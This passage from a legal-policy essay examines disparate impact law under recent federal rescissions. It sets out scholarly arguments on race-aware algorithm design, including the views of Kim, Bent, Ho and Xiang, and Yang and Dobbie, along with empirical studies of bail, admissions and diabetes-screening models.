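These objections make it doubtful that the three limits describe current law. They are less useful for predicting what the Supreme Court will do, because the majority in *Callais* was willing to revise a test that courts had applied for 40 years.

### What federal agencies have done

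The opinion is part of a longer campaign. President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281 in April 2025, directing the EEOC and other agencies to deprioritize disparate impact enforcement, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026). The Justice Department quotes the order's claim that the doctrine creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes. That overstates the doctrine, since an employer whose test produces a large disparity can still win by showing that the test is job-related.

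On December 10, 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, which governs recipients of federal money. The Transportation Department announced in June 2026 that it was rescinding its own disparate impact rule, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The Education Department did the same in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). Private plaintiffs have been unable to enforce these regulations since *Sandoval*, so once the responsible agency withdraws its rule, nobody can use Title VI against the unintended effects of a model.

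In January, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD, 2026) proposed to remove its disparate impact regulations under the Fair Housing Act and leave the matter to the courts. The Legal Defense Fund opposed this in its *LDF Comment on NPRM Rescinding HUD Disparate Impact Rule*, arguing that Congress had prohibited unjustified discriminatory effects as well as open exclusion. Tenants could still sue a landlord over a model because the Supreme Court recognized disparate impact claims in *Inclusive Communities*, but there would be no federal rules on what each side must prove.

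In August HUD (2026) proposed to drop liability for unequal effects from its Title VI rules too. Much like the Office of Legal Counsel, it argues that a recipient of federal money may not know its program has unequal outcomes until it investigates, so liability for those outcomes pushes the recipient to consider race and perhaps to change the results. The proposal would also delete a requirement that recipients take affirmative action to overcome the effects of past discrimination. HUD thinks the Constitution allows narrowly tailored remedies for a recipient's own past discrimination but does not require them.

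On June 29, three weeks after the opinion, the EEOC voted to rescind its 1979 affirmative action guidelines, defending the vote with the "same protections" language from *Ames* (EEOC, 2026). According to DirectEmployers (2026), an employer whose affirmative action plan followed the guidelines could previously defend itself by showing that it had relied on the guidelines in good faith. It can't use that defense for anything it does after the rescission. However, the EEOC cannot overrule the Supreme Court, and *Weber* and *Johnson*, which allow some voluntary plans, still stand (J. J. Keller, *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans*, 2026).

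On July 21 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which companies with at least 100 employees count their workers by race, sex and job category. *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026) quotes the agency's argument that the requirement may promote discrimination instead of reducing it. Kim and Eisler had cited these reports as a precedent for making employers disclose the results of their algorithms by group. On October 28 the EEOC also withdrew its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records, which had warned employers that screening people by criminal history could have an unlawful disparate impact.

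The Uniform Guidelines may be rescinded next. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines for review. The Uniform Guidelines contain the four-fifths rule and the standards for validating tests. Without them, a company checking a model would have to rely on court decisions, state law and ordinary statistics.

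Some states disagree with the federal position. The National Fair Housing Alliance, or NFHA (2026), reported that on September 17 fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance on housing, lending, employment, education and health care. The attorneys general affirmed that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable and said they will continue to enforce them. A company that stops auditing a model because of the federal position could still face a state investigation over that model.

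The Supreme Court may soon address part of the dispute. Law360's *Employment Authority* reports that a case about disparate impact liability is headed there and may affect employment law.

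## The view that designing with race in mind is often lawful

The Office of Legal Counsel treats a neutral change as discrimination if someone made it to alter racial balance. Pauline Kim had argued nearly the opposite four years earlier, in *Race-Aware Algorithms*. In Kim's view, much of what designers do to reduce racial disparities doesn't discriminate against anyone, so they don't need to justify it. Other scholars reach a similar result with a harder argument. They accept that a race-aware design classifies people by race, and then defend it as lawful affirmative action.

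If a white applicant can't prove disparate treatment, the employer wins without having to defend its reasons. If he can, the employer needs a valid affirmative action plan, and a government agency's use of race must survive strict scrutiny, which few racial classifications do. Kim thinks scholars who begin with affirmative action concede disparate treatment, an issue on which designers could often win.

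### Knowing about race and deciding by race

Kim's argument depends on distinguishing awareness of race from classifying individuals by it. The Census Bureau asks people their race, and police circulate suspect descriptions that include race, but courts have not applied strict scrutiny to either practice. In *Parents Involved* (2007), the Supreme Court struck down plans that used individual students' race to assign them to schools. Justice Kennedy, whose vote decided the case, wrote separately that school boards could still consider the racial makeup of neighborhoods when choosing sites for new schools and drawing attendance zones.

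Employers have similar freedom under Title VII. In *Duffy v. Wolle*, a man sued after an employer advertised a job nationally to attract a diverse pool of applicants and then hired a woman. The federal appeals court ruled against him. The wider search had probably lowered his chances, but the only harm to white men was having to compete with a larger pool of qualified applicants. The law does not protect anyone from that.

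Kim applies this distinction to each stage of building a model:

| Stage | Example | Kim's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Comparing selection rates by race | Lawful |
| Repairing data | Collecting more records from a group with few, or dropping biased ratings | Lawful |
| Redefining the outcome | Predicting illness instead of the cost of care | Lawful |
| Removing an input during training | Dropping an irrelevant input that widens a racial gap | Lawful if the designer has a good reason |
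| Automatic constraint in training | Adjusting the model until the gap closes | Uncertain |
| Race at prediction time | Letting an input count differently for different groups | Uncertain, but sometimes defensible |
| Group-specific cutoffs | Taking the same percentage of each group | Probably unlawful |

The lawful uses change the process for everyone. Suppose supervisors consistently underrate Black employees who are just as productive as their colleagues. If the designers delete the ratings, some white employees lose an advantage, but Kim argues that nobody is entitled to a model that favors them unfairly. Another example is changing what the algorithm that used the cost of care to choose patients for extra help predicts. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that a version that predicted chronic conditions was about as accurate and had a much smaller racial disparity. Designers who switched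 to that version would have race in mind, but the new model would judge each patient by illness.

The training stage is harder to judge because similar techniques can serve different purposes. A designer might find that a model relies on high school activities that have nothing to do with the job, and remove them because they disadvantage Black applicants. Another designer might let software delete inputs until selection rates match. Kim expects courts to be more suspicious of a method the more it seems to pursue proportional results, and less suspicious the better designers can explain what was wrong with each input they removed. A penalty on the gap between groups would be hard to defend under this test.

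### Who loses when there is no correct model

Kim also has to answer the applicant who says he lost the job because of a race-aware model. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), Justice Neil Gorsuch described the usual test of causation: "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes." This test seems easy to apply to a model that uses race at prediction time.

Kim thinks a court should instead ask what would have happened to the applicant if the model's designers had not considered race, because they are the people the law regulates. Often nobody can know, since the designers would still have had to choose an outcome, a dataset, a type of model and a random sample of records to train it on. Even removing one person's record from the training data can reverse the result for somebody else. Because there is no single correct model to compare against, a rejected applicant can show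 at most that his odds changed. He may not be able to show even that, since a race-aware design can help some white applicants and hurt others.

This argument is strongest for a model that a company builds from scratch. It is weaker when the company replaces one finished model with another, as the delivery company did with its retrained model. That company can run both models on the same applicants and list everyone whose result changed. An applicant from group A who passed the old model and failed the new one knows that he would have passed if the company had kept the old model.

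Kim would still have a second answer that doesn't depend on an unknown baseline. On Kim's reading of *Ricci*, New Haven went wrong by throwing out the results of an announced examination after particular firefighters had spent time and money preparing for it. People who have not yet applied to the delivery company have no comparable stake in its old model. If the company changes models before they apply, they are in much the same position as the plaintiff in *Duffy*.

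A plaintiff could reply that Title VII also makes an employer liable if race was a "motivating factor" in an employment practice, even if other factors contributed. Under that standard, he would not have to prove that he would have been hired under another model. The case would depend on whether choosing a model counts as the practice, or only the later decision to reject him. Kim holds that only the rejection counts, while the Office of Legal Counsel's position on racial balancing requires something close to treating the choice of model as the practice.

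### Courts on redesigned tests

The best precedent for choosing a model because of its smaller disparity is probably *Hayden v. County of Nassau*, which a federal appeals court in New York decided in 1999. The county had settled a discrimination suit by the Justice Department by agreeing to develop a police entrance examination with less disparate impact. More than 25,000 people took the new 25-section examination in 1994. After analyzing the answers, the designers chose nine sections that together were valid and had a smaller racial disparity, and scored everyone on only those nine.

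White and Latino applicants who scored poorly on the examination sued. The court accepted that the county had designed it with race in mind, but found no racial classification because every applicant answered the same questions and was scored the same way. It also held that intending to reduce harm to Black applicants is not the same as intending to harm others. The ban on adjusting scores by race did not apply either, since the county had not changed anyone's score because of race.

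Choosing nine of 25 examination sections is much like choosing one of several hundred models. But the Nassau designers chose the sections after people had taken the examination, which makes the case uncomfortably similar to *Ricci*. The main difference is that Nassau's applicants had no results to lose when the county decided how to score the examination.

After *Ricci*, the same appeals court returned to the question in *Maraschiello v. City of Buffalo Police Department* (2013). A white officer had the top score on a promotion examination, but the city adopted a new examination and promoted someone from the new list. The court ruled for the city. Buffalo had overhauled its testing, whereas New Haven had rejected one set of results because of who had passed. An employer that replaces a model as part of a general revision can cite this case, but an employer that orders a new model after seeing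 which applicants succeeded is closer to New Haven.

*Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* concerned whether a school board could use race-neutral means to pursue a racial aim. Thomas Jefferson High School, a selective public school in Virginia, admitted very few Black and Hispanic students. In 2020 the board dropped its admissions tests, reserved places for the top 1.5% of students at each public middle school, and gave credit for circumstances such as poverty. Application readers did not know applicants' race. Asian American students' share of offers fell from about 73% to 54%, and a group of parents and others sued.

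A federal appeals court upheld the policy 2–1 in 2023. The majority compared Asian Americans' share of the offers with their share of the applicants, which was about 49%, and concluded that the policy did not disadvantage them. It also found no intent to harm them. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2024. Justice Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, objected that the appeals court would allow intentional discrimination against a group as long as the group still did well.

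The two sides used different baselines, and the choice would matter just as much for the delivery company. Under its retrained model, group A has 295 of the 550 places, or 54%, although it makes up half the pool. Group A would not be harmed under the appeals court's comparison, but it has 35 fewer places than under the old model. The Supreme Court has not decided which baseline is right. It declined to hear the case, which left the policy in place but did not endorse the appeals court's reasoning.

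### Justifying a classification

Some designs do classify people by race and need a legal justification. In *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, Jason Bent looks for that justification in two Supreme Court decisions on Title VII.

In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), Kaiser Aluminum and its union reserved half the places in a training program for Black workers, who held 1.83% of the skilled craft jobs at the plant but made up 39% of the local labor force. Kaiser rejected Brian Weber, a white worker with more seniority than some of the Black workers it accepted. The Court ruled against him because the plan aimed to break down old patterns of segregation, did not take an existing job from any white worker or bar white workers from advancing, and would end once the racial imbalance was gone.

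*Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987) extended this reasoning to sex. Paul Johnson and Diane Joyce applied to become a road dispatcher for a California county. Johnson scored 75 in an interview and Joyce 73. The agency, which had no women in its 238 skilled craft jobs, considered sex as one factor and chose Joyce. The Court upheld the choice.

Bent argues that an employer could defend a race-aware constraint on the same terms. The employer would need to show a "manifest" imbalance in a job that had traditionally been segregated, a constraint that left other applicants a real chance, and a plan to end the constraint once the imbalance was gone. The last condition is easier to build into a model than into managers' habits. The first is a serious limit, because a company with a biased model but no history of segregation in the job may not qualify. Kim objects that if every race-aware design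 had to meet these conditions, some employers would stop looking for bias. The ban on adjusting test scores is another obstacle, since neither *Weber* nor *Johnson* involved it.

Public agencies also have to satisfy the Constitution. Ho and Xiang think the college admissions cases could never have helped them do so. In *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a University of Michigan system that gave minority applicants 20 points out of a possible 150. On the same day, in *Grutter v. Bollinger*, it allowed Michigan's law school to consider race flexibly without assigning it points. Algorithms have to use numbers, so they can't comply with a rule that allows race to be considered only if it isn't quantified.

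Ho and Xiang turn instead to government contracting, where courts have allowed numerical preferences. Some programs adjust bid prices so that a minority-owned firm can win with a somewhat higher bid. The government must have a "strong basis in evidence" that it contributed to discrimination, and the remedy must fit that evidence. The evidence usually comes from a study that compares minority-owned firms' share of qualified firms with their share of contracts.

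For a model, this would determine the size of the correction. Suppose an agency's Black applicants score 12 points lower than its white applicants, and a study shows that the agency's own biased interviewers caused 5 points of the gap. The agency could correct for those 5 points but not the full 12. Knowing the cause can also change the form of the correction. Ho and Xiang imagine a technology company whose minority applicants avoided elective computer science courses because they felt alienated there. The number of courses is then a poor measure of these applicants' ability, so the sensible correction is to give it less weight for them, which is more precise than lowering their passing score.

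But the company did not run those courses, and Ho and Xiang acknowledge that their approach may leave such a bias uncorrected because the company did not cause it. An agency that trains a model on a private firm's records has the same problem. Ho and Xiang point out that the Supreme Court has allowed governments to act when they were "passive participants" in a discriminatory market, which might help some agencies. Kim warns that an agency that assembles proof of its own past discrimination gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it.

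### What survives *SFFA* and *Callais*

*SFFA* ended diversity as a justification in admissions but kept an exception for remedying specific, identified discrimination that broke the law. Ho and Xiang's approach depends on that exception, so it remains available in principle, though it has become narrower in practice. Weeks after *SFFA*, in *Ultima Services Corp. v. U.S. Department of Agriculture*, a federal judge in Tennessee relied on the decision to stop the Small Business Administration from presuming that members of certain racial groups were socially disadvantaged. The program lacked both evidence of specific discrimination and an end point. A calibrated model could supply an end point, but evidence of specific discrimination would be as hard to find as before.

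After *Callais*, an agency that says disparate impact law required it to use race would probably have to prove that. Louisiana failed to prove in that case that the Voting Rights Act required it to use race.

Lower courts must still follow *Weber* and *Johnson* because those cases interpret Title VII, which was not at issue in *SFFA* or *Callais*. But the two precedents seem unlikely to last. In *SFFA*, Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justice Thomas, wrote that Title VI and Title VII both require individual equality without regard to race, and the unanimous decision in *Ames* supports that reading. A private employer can still use Bent's defense, but without the support of the EEOC's guidelines.

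Later decisions have weakened Kim's argument less, because it doesn't need an exception. Writing before *SFFA*, Kim thought the Court was unlikely to declare all race consciousness suspect. The Court did not do so, though Chief Justice Roberts warned universities not to restore the forbidden system by indirect means. Kim had also cited redistricting cases in which legislators could know about race as long as it didn't dominate their decisions. *Callais* weakens the argument more than *SFFA* did, because the Court now insists that challengers draw their maps without using race as a criterion.

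Audits, repairs to data and better outcome measures are still fairly safe legally, because designers can explain each as a way to make the model measure the right thing. The legality of an automatic constraint was already uncertain in 2022, and using one is riskier now. The remaining dispute is over the designers' purpose. If the Supreme Court adopts the Office of Legal Counsel's view of racial balancing, even replacing a badly chosen outcome could be unlawful when the designers did it to narrow a racial gap. If the Court accepts Jacob Eisler's argument, which Yunsieg Kim and Eisler mention, that disparate impact law is permissible under current equal protection doctrine, designers who revise a model to comply with that law will face much less legal risk.

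### Training with race and scoring without it

Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, propose a method that uses race in training to keep it from influencing predictions. The method addresses a problem with trait-blind models, which are trained without data on race and so give extra weight to inputs correlated with it.

Their invented example has 50 Black and 50 white defendants. Of the Black defendants, 40 have a criminal record, compared with 15 of the white defendants. With race included, the trainer estimates the chance that a defendant will miss a court date as:

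$$\text{risk} = 0.038 + 0.541 \times \text{record} + 0.330 \times \text{Black}$$

"Record" and "Black" are each 1 for yes and 0 for no. A record therefore adds 54 percentage points to the risk among people of the same race. If the designers delete race and train again, the weight on a record rises. Of the 55 people with records, 73% are Black, compared with 22% of the 45 people without, a difference of about 0.505. The record picks up that share of the missing weight on race:

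$$0.541 + 0.330 \times 0.505 \approx 0.71$$

Yang and Dobbie call the additional 17 points a proxy effect. Everyone with a record receives the points, and Black defendants are more likely to have a record.

In their main method, which they call colorblinding inputs, designers first train the model with race included, which gives a record its proper weight of 0.541. The designers then score everyone using the same value for race, the population average, which is 0.5 here because half the defendants are Black. A person without a record gets 0.038 + 0.330 × 0.5, or about 20%, whatever their race, so the score can be calculated without knowing a new defendant's race.

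Yang and Dobbie's other method trains the model on white defendants alone and applies the resulting weights to everyone. They suggest it for cases where biased policing has made the records of Black defendants less reliable. In the example, the four models would give these scores:

| Model | White, no record | White, record | Black, no record | Black, record | Gap between group averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
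| Race included | 4% | 58% | 37% | 91% | 60 points |
| Race deleted | 11% | 82% | 11% | 82% | 35 points |
| Colorblinding inputs | 20% | 74% | 20% | 74% | 27 points |
| Trained on white defendants | 0% | 67% | 0% | 67% | 33 points |

A gap remains under colorblinding because more Black defendants have records. Yang and Dobbie don't consider that gap unwarranted under their definition, and they don't try to equalize results. They admit that the method can't correct records that exist only because of police bias, or outcomes measured unfairly.

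Yang and Dobbie argue that the method respects anticlassification better than deleting race does, since two people who differ only in race get the same score and no other input stands in for race. They compare the training step to collecting census data. Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, two other legal scholars, say the process in a real sense explicitly discriminates in order to prevent the effects of discrimination. Yang and Dobbie reject that description because no decision about an individual depends on the individual's race. Their method also has the advantage that a designer can adopt it without aiming for any particular racial balance, unlike a penalty on the racial gap.

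But it does not always help the disadvantaged group. In the example of the saleswomen whom managers always rated low, a model trained with data on sex predicts 40 more units of sales for a high rating than for a low one. If the firm then enters the same value for sex for everyone, the model predicts 130 for high-rated men and 90 for everybody else. The average prediction is 20 units higher for men than for women, compared with 13.3 under the model trained without data on sex. That model gave the ratings less weight, which helped the women. To correct the ratings fully, the firm would have to use each person's sex when making predictions.

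### Results for New York City

Yang and Dobbie tested both methods on 264,379 Black and white men arrested in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013 and released before trial. Every input they examined was correlated with race, including the current charge and past convictions. Black defendants were 3.5 percentage points more likely to miss court than white defendants whose other inputs were the same. When Yang and Dobbie removed race as an input, the weights on the other inputs changed slightly. For example, a drunk driving charge lowered the predicted risk by 7.2 percentage points instead of 6.4.

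They then simulated releasing the half of the defendants with the lowest predicted risk. The release rates below follow from their figures and the makeup of the sample, which was 76% Black:

| Model | Black share of those released | Black defendants released | White defendants released | Released defendants who missed court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race included | 63.6% | 41.9% | 75.3% | 8.35% |
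| Race deleted | 69.5% | 45.8% | 63.1% | 8.38% |
| Colorblinding inputs | 70.4% | 46.4% | 61.3% | 8.40% |
| Trained on white defendants | 70.3% | 46.3% | 61.5% | 8.42% |

Giving the model race at prediction time hurt Black defendants badly, and removing it brought most of the improvement. Colorblinding the inputs raised the Black share of those released by only another 0.9 percentage points. Yang and Dobbie estimate that across the city this would have meant 3,500 more Black defendants released over the period, with 76 more missed court appearances. That is a small increase in missed appearances for the number released, but most of the disparity remains, as the ratio of the Black release rate to the white rate rises only from 0.73 to 0.76.

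The advantage shrinks as a city releases more people. At a release rate of 90%, colorblinding adds 0.05 points to the Black share. At 70%, the model trained on white defendants does slightly worse for Black defendants than deleting race does. The simulation also covers only people judges had released, so it can't show how the models would work for those judges kept in jail.

Yang and Dobbie used simple models that add up weighted inputs. Talia Gillis, another legal scholar, objected that their method fails with machine learning, because a trainer that selects its own inputs may include race in one sample of the data and leave it out in the next. Yang and Dobbie answer that designers can remove the effect of race from each input before training. This could create a new legal problem. Removing race from a criminal record means, roughly, subtracting the average for the person's group. If designers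 make the same adjustment for new defendants, they need to know each one's race, and two people of different races with identical records will get different scores. Training on white defendants alone avoids this problem, because race is never an input.

### The hair-length problem

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, examined models that use a protected trait in training, to equalize results, but not when making predictions. Zach Harned and Hanna Wallach have defended this approach as a lawful middle course, and Kim notes that some vendors of hiring software advertise it. Lipton and colleagues found that such a model can use other inputs as proxies for the trait. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020), which Lipton co-wrote, recounts their best-known example, a model that equalizes results for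 men and women by giving weight to hair length.

Some invented figures show how this happens. A company wants to hire 1,000 people from 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and all that matters for the job is experience, which 600 of the men and 400 of the women have. Long hair has nothing to do with experience, but 90% of the women and 10% of the men have it. An ordinary model would hire the 1,000 experienced people. If the company instead requires equal numbers of men and women but withholds sex at prediction time, the best the model can do is:

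- hire all 420 experienced people with long hair
- hire 80% of the 580 experienced people with short hair
- hire 20% of the 580 inexperienced people with long hair

This produces 500 men and 500 women. But 8 experienced women are rejected because they have short hair, and 8 inexperienced men are hired because theirs is long. Lipton and colleagues call this discrimination within a group. In total, the company hires 116 inexperienced people. If it used sex openly, it could hire 500 experienced men, all 400 experienced women and 100 inexperienced women. Hiding the trait therefore makes the workforce less experienced without making the company's treatment of men and women more neutral.

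Kim answers that losses of accuracy and harm to some members of a group are reasons to choose a different method, but do not make a method unlawful. That answer is fair but incomplete, because the finding that the model treats men and women differently through a proxy is a more direct legal threat. Kim accepts that this finding leaves the legal status of these automatic methods unclear.

Yang and Dobbie's method largely avoids the problem because it doesn't require equal results. If sex were included in training, training would show that experience explains who is good at the job and that hair length adds nothing, so hair length would get no weight. The hair-length example is therefore a stronger objection to forcing equal results through a model that doesn't use the trait as an input than to using the trait in training. It also shows why Kim's demand for a substantive reason is useful. A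 company that removes a biased rating can explain what was wrong with it, but its only reason for rewarding long hair would be that doing so equalized the results.

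## How much disadvantaged groups gain in studies and in use

Supporters of disparate benefit and of race-aware design assume that models can help disadvantaged groups. Most of the evidence comes from simulations that rerun past decisions using a model. Some measure how much a group gains from accuracy alone, and others measure how much it gains when the model is also given a protected trait. Studies of scores in actual use are harder to find, and most report less encouraging results.

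### Jail and bail in New York City

Judges in New York City decide whether many defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. State law required them to base this decision on the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model to predict that risk on five years of the city's cases, using each defendant's age, current charge and prior record. Race was not an input, so any gain for Black or Hispanic defendants came only from better prediction.

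If the city had followed the model, it could have jailed 42% fewer people with no increase in missed court dates or rearrests, because judges released some very high-risk people and jailed many low-risk ones. A defendant with a 60% chance of missing court adds as many expected absences as four defendants with a 15% chance each. Jailing the first defendant instead of the other four keeps expected absences the same with three fewer people in jail. The judges gave too much weight to the current charge and too little to the prior record, so they jailed too many people accused of felonies and too few accused of misdemeanors.

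About 50,000 people spent time in the city's jails each year, so a 42% cut would have kept about 20,000 of them out of jail. Black and Hispanic defendants accounted for nearly 90% of jail stays. If detention had fallen by the same percentage in every group, about 18,000 of the people kept out would have been Black or Hispanic.

This is a large disparate benefit, but it reflects who was in jail to begin with. A lottery that freed 42% of detainees at random would help the same groups in the same proportions. With the model, the city could free that many without more missed court dates. An equal percentage cut also does not change relative disparities. If judges jail 20% of Black defendants and 10% of white defendants, cutting both rates by 42% gives 11.6% and 5.8%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 5.8, but Black defendants are still twice as likely to go to jail.

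The main problem with any such simulation is that nobody knows whether the people judges jailed would have come to court. Researchers can narrow the uncertainty because chance largely determines which judge hears a case. Suppose a strict judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and 8 of them miss court. A lenient judge with a similar 100 releases 90, and 14 miss court. If the strict judge had released everyone, at least 14 would probably have missed court, and at most 24, since all 10 of the lenient judge's detainees might have missed court too. So between 6 and 16 of the strict judge's 30 detainees would have missed court, or 20% to 53%.

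Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, used bounds of this kind to reanalyze the same data. They looked at 243,118 cases heard by the 25 busiest judges. No private information or plausible preferences could explain the decisions of at least 20% of these judges. Those judges reacted too little to differences in risk, and a statistical rule would have done at least as well as they did under a range of assumptions about how bad jail is compared with a missed court date.

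This supports the claim that judges make harmful mistakes, but it is a more modest finding than a 42% cut. It assumes that some recorded facts affect a judge's decision only because they bear on risk. A judge who releases some defendants for other reasons could look mistaken when they only have a different aim. The data end in 2013, and New York changed its bail rules substantially in 2019, so nobody should expect the same cut today.

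### Accuracy gains outside the courts

Better predictions can also help people whom the model never scores. Kleinberg and colleagues cite work by Aaron Chalfin and coauthors suggesting that predictive models could help police departments avoid hiring officers likely to shoot or abuse people, and help schools hire better teachers. Police misconduct falls disproportionately on disadvantaged residents, and poor students tend to get the least effective teachers, so these groups should gain most. An audit of selection rates would miss this benefit because it compares only applicants. The size of the benefit for each group is an inference, though, because the hiring research concerns the quality of the officers and teachers.

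In mortgage lending, however, Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from machine learning. *Predictably Unequal?*, by Andreas Fuster and coauthors, compared machine learning with traditional statistics for predicting defaults on U.S. mortgages, and found that machine learning also widened the differences in interest rates between groups. The invented car loan example followed the same pattern.

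The two results are compatible because they involve different uses of a prediction. The bail simulation held missed court dates constant and used all the extra accuracy to reduce a punishment that fell mainly on Black and Hispanic defendants. A lender normally uses extra accuracy to charge risky borrowers more.

### College admissions with race as an input

The best-known evidence for letting a model use a protected trait is a simulation of college admissions. Kleinberg and colleagues used a national survey that followed students from eighth grade in 1988 into their mid-20s. They predicted which of the 4,274 white and 469 Black students who had attended a four-year college would have a college grade average below 2.75.

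One study compared three models for college admissions. The race-blind model did not receive students' race. The second used high school records pre-processed so that Black and white students had the same averages. The third was race-aware. When the share of admitted students with a GPA below 2.75 was held at 14%, Black students made up 7% of the class under the race-blind model, 11% with pre-processing and 19% under the race-aware model. They were about 10% of the students in the data.

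The race-aware model did better because high school records predicted college grades differently for Black and white students. The race-blind model put some Black students in the second-riskiest tenth of applicants when they belonged in the safest tenth. It rejected these students and admitted weaker Black students instead.

However, these percentages reflect both better ranking and group-specific cutoffs. For every model, including the race-blind one, the researchers ranked Black and white applicants separately and chose how far down each list to go.

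A rough calculation shows how the two work together. Suppose 12% of the white students the college admits end up below 2.75, whichever model it uses. In a class of 100 with 7 Black students, about 11 white students fall below 2.75, so about 3 of the 7 Black students can too if the total is to stay at 14. With 19 Black students, about 10 white students fall below it, so about 4 of the 19 can. The better ranking lets the college find 19 Black students of whom about 23% fall below 2.75, compared with about 41% of the 7. But the college still has to choose to admit students from further down its ranking of Black applicants.

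The race-aware model might not help Black applicants if everyone faced the same cutoff. Black students in the survey had lower college grades on average, so a model that uses race could predict lower grades for many of them. In Yang and Dobbie's bail simulation, which had a single cutoff, the model that used race at prediction time released fewer Black defendants than the model that didn't.

*Algorithmic Fairness* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) argues as a general principle that a decision-maker who cares about fairness should still use the most accurate prediction and pursue fairness in how they use it, for example by setting different thresholds for different groups. The economic argument is persuasive, but it places the fairness adjustment in the step that the law restricts most. Since *SFFA*, a college that admits students from separate racial lists would almost certainly lose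 in court. Pre-processing doesn't avoid the problem, because it also requires knowing each new applicant's race.

Later research gives further reason for caution. ACT (2025), which makes one of the main admissions tests, found that leaving race out of predictions of first-year grades did not introduce notable bias and might even improve fairness. ACT has an interest in showing that colleges can rely on its test, but its results may also differ from those of Kleinberg and colleagues because of the data. The public survey file that Kleinberg and colleagues used lacked SAT and ACT scores, so they used other achievement tests. Race may add less to a model's predictions when the model has better academic information.

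*Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support* (2024) found that removing race made results more arbitrary for most applicants. The study trained the same kind of model repeatedly on random resamples of one dataset and checked whether each applicant's rank changed. Under any policy, with or without race, at most 9% of applicants consistently ranked in the top 20%, compared with the 20% who would have if the rankings had been perfectly stable. So even if a group's share of admissions is predictable, random variation in the training data decides the result for many of its members.

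Prediction errors can also be more common for disadvantaged groups. Education Week (2024) reported on research that used several models to predict who would finish a bachelor's degree within eight years of high school. The models wrongly predicted failure for about 20% of Black and Hispanic students, compared with 12% of white students. A college that relied on such predictions would turn away proportionally more Black and Hispanic students who would have graduated.

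### Diabetes screening, mortgages and parole

Diabetes screening offers a cleaner test of what a protected trait adds, because screening one patient does not prevent another from being screened. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023) used national health survey data on about 18,000 American adults from 2011 to 2018 to compare a model that used only age and body mass index with one that also used race and ethnicity. Screening is generally worthwhile for people with a diabetes risk above about 1.5%.

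The diabetes model without race underestimated risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for white patients. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, give the example of a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5. The model estimates this patient's risk at 1.15%, which is too low to recommend screening, but about 2% of such patients have diabetes. Under this model, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a screening that should benefit them, and about 9% of white patients would have a screening whose drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

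These are substantial errors, but Coots and colleagues found that correcting them was worth surprisingly little. They set the cost of a screening at 1 and the benefit of detecting diabetes at 70, so the expected value of screening someone is:

$$70 \times \text{risk} - 1$$

If a screening costs \$100, counting the patient's time, the Asian patient with a 2% risk loses about \$40 on average by missing it. Most people are far enough from the 1.5% threshold that both models lead to the same advice, and the rest are so close to it that the advice makes little difference.

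| Group | Same advice from both models | Average gain per person from using race |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 84% | \$7.70 |
| White | 93% | \$1.60 |
| Hispanic | 96% | \$0.05 |
| Black | 97% | \$0.04 |

The average gain across the population is about \$1.50 a person. White patients gain more than Black or Hispanic patients, who gain almost nothing even though the model without race underestimated their risk too. So a trait-aware model can be more accurate for everyone without bringing much benefit to the groups people usually have in mind. Coots and colleagues conclude that the medical gain may not justify using race if doing so damages trust in doctors.

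The gain is larger when a resource is scarce. If there were only enough money to screen the riskiest half of Americans, the threshold would rise to about 6%. At that risk a screening is worth 70 × 0.06 − 1 = 3.2, or \$320, so giving it to the wrong person is a more serious mistake. Coots and colleagues estimate that using race would then help minority patients roughly ten times as much. Jobs and places at selective colleges are also scarce, so the small benefit in diabetes screening doesn't show that the benefit in hiring or admissions would be small.

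The diabetes data also show why using a trait to make predictions more accurate can have the opposite effect from setting a separate cutoff for each group. At the 1.5% threshold, an accurate model would lead to screening for 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues calculate that screening the riskiest 85% of each group would require a threshold of about 2.5% for Asian patients and 1% for white patients. These separate cutoffs would harm members of both groups, because some Asian patients would miss a useful test and some white patients would have an unnecessary one. In the college simulation, separate cutoffs helped Black applicants.

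*Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) reports a similar result for 477,558 patients, of whom 94.3% were white and 2.1% Asian. Using a diabetes prediction model benefited every ethnic group and reduced the inequalities between them. Leaving ethnicity out of the model made it less useful for Asian patients, equivalent to correctly reassuring 32 fewer people per 10,000. That estimate is considerably uncertain, but its range of 16 to 49 excludes zero.

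Talia Gillis's *The Input Fallacy* (2022) uses data on real mortgages to simulate how an algorithm would price loans. Removing race from the inputs did not reliably stop the algorithm from using racial information, and including protected traits could sometimes reduce disparities. But the prices were simulated, and a real lender that knew borrowers' race could use it to find people who would accept a worse offer.

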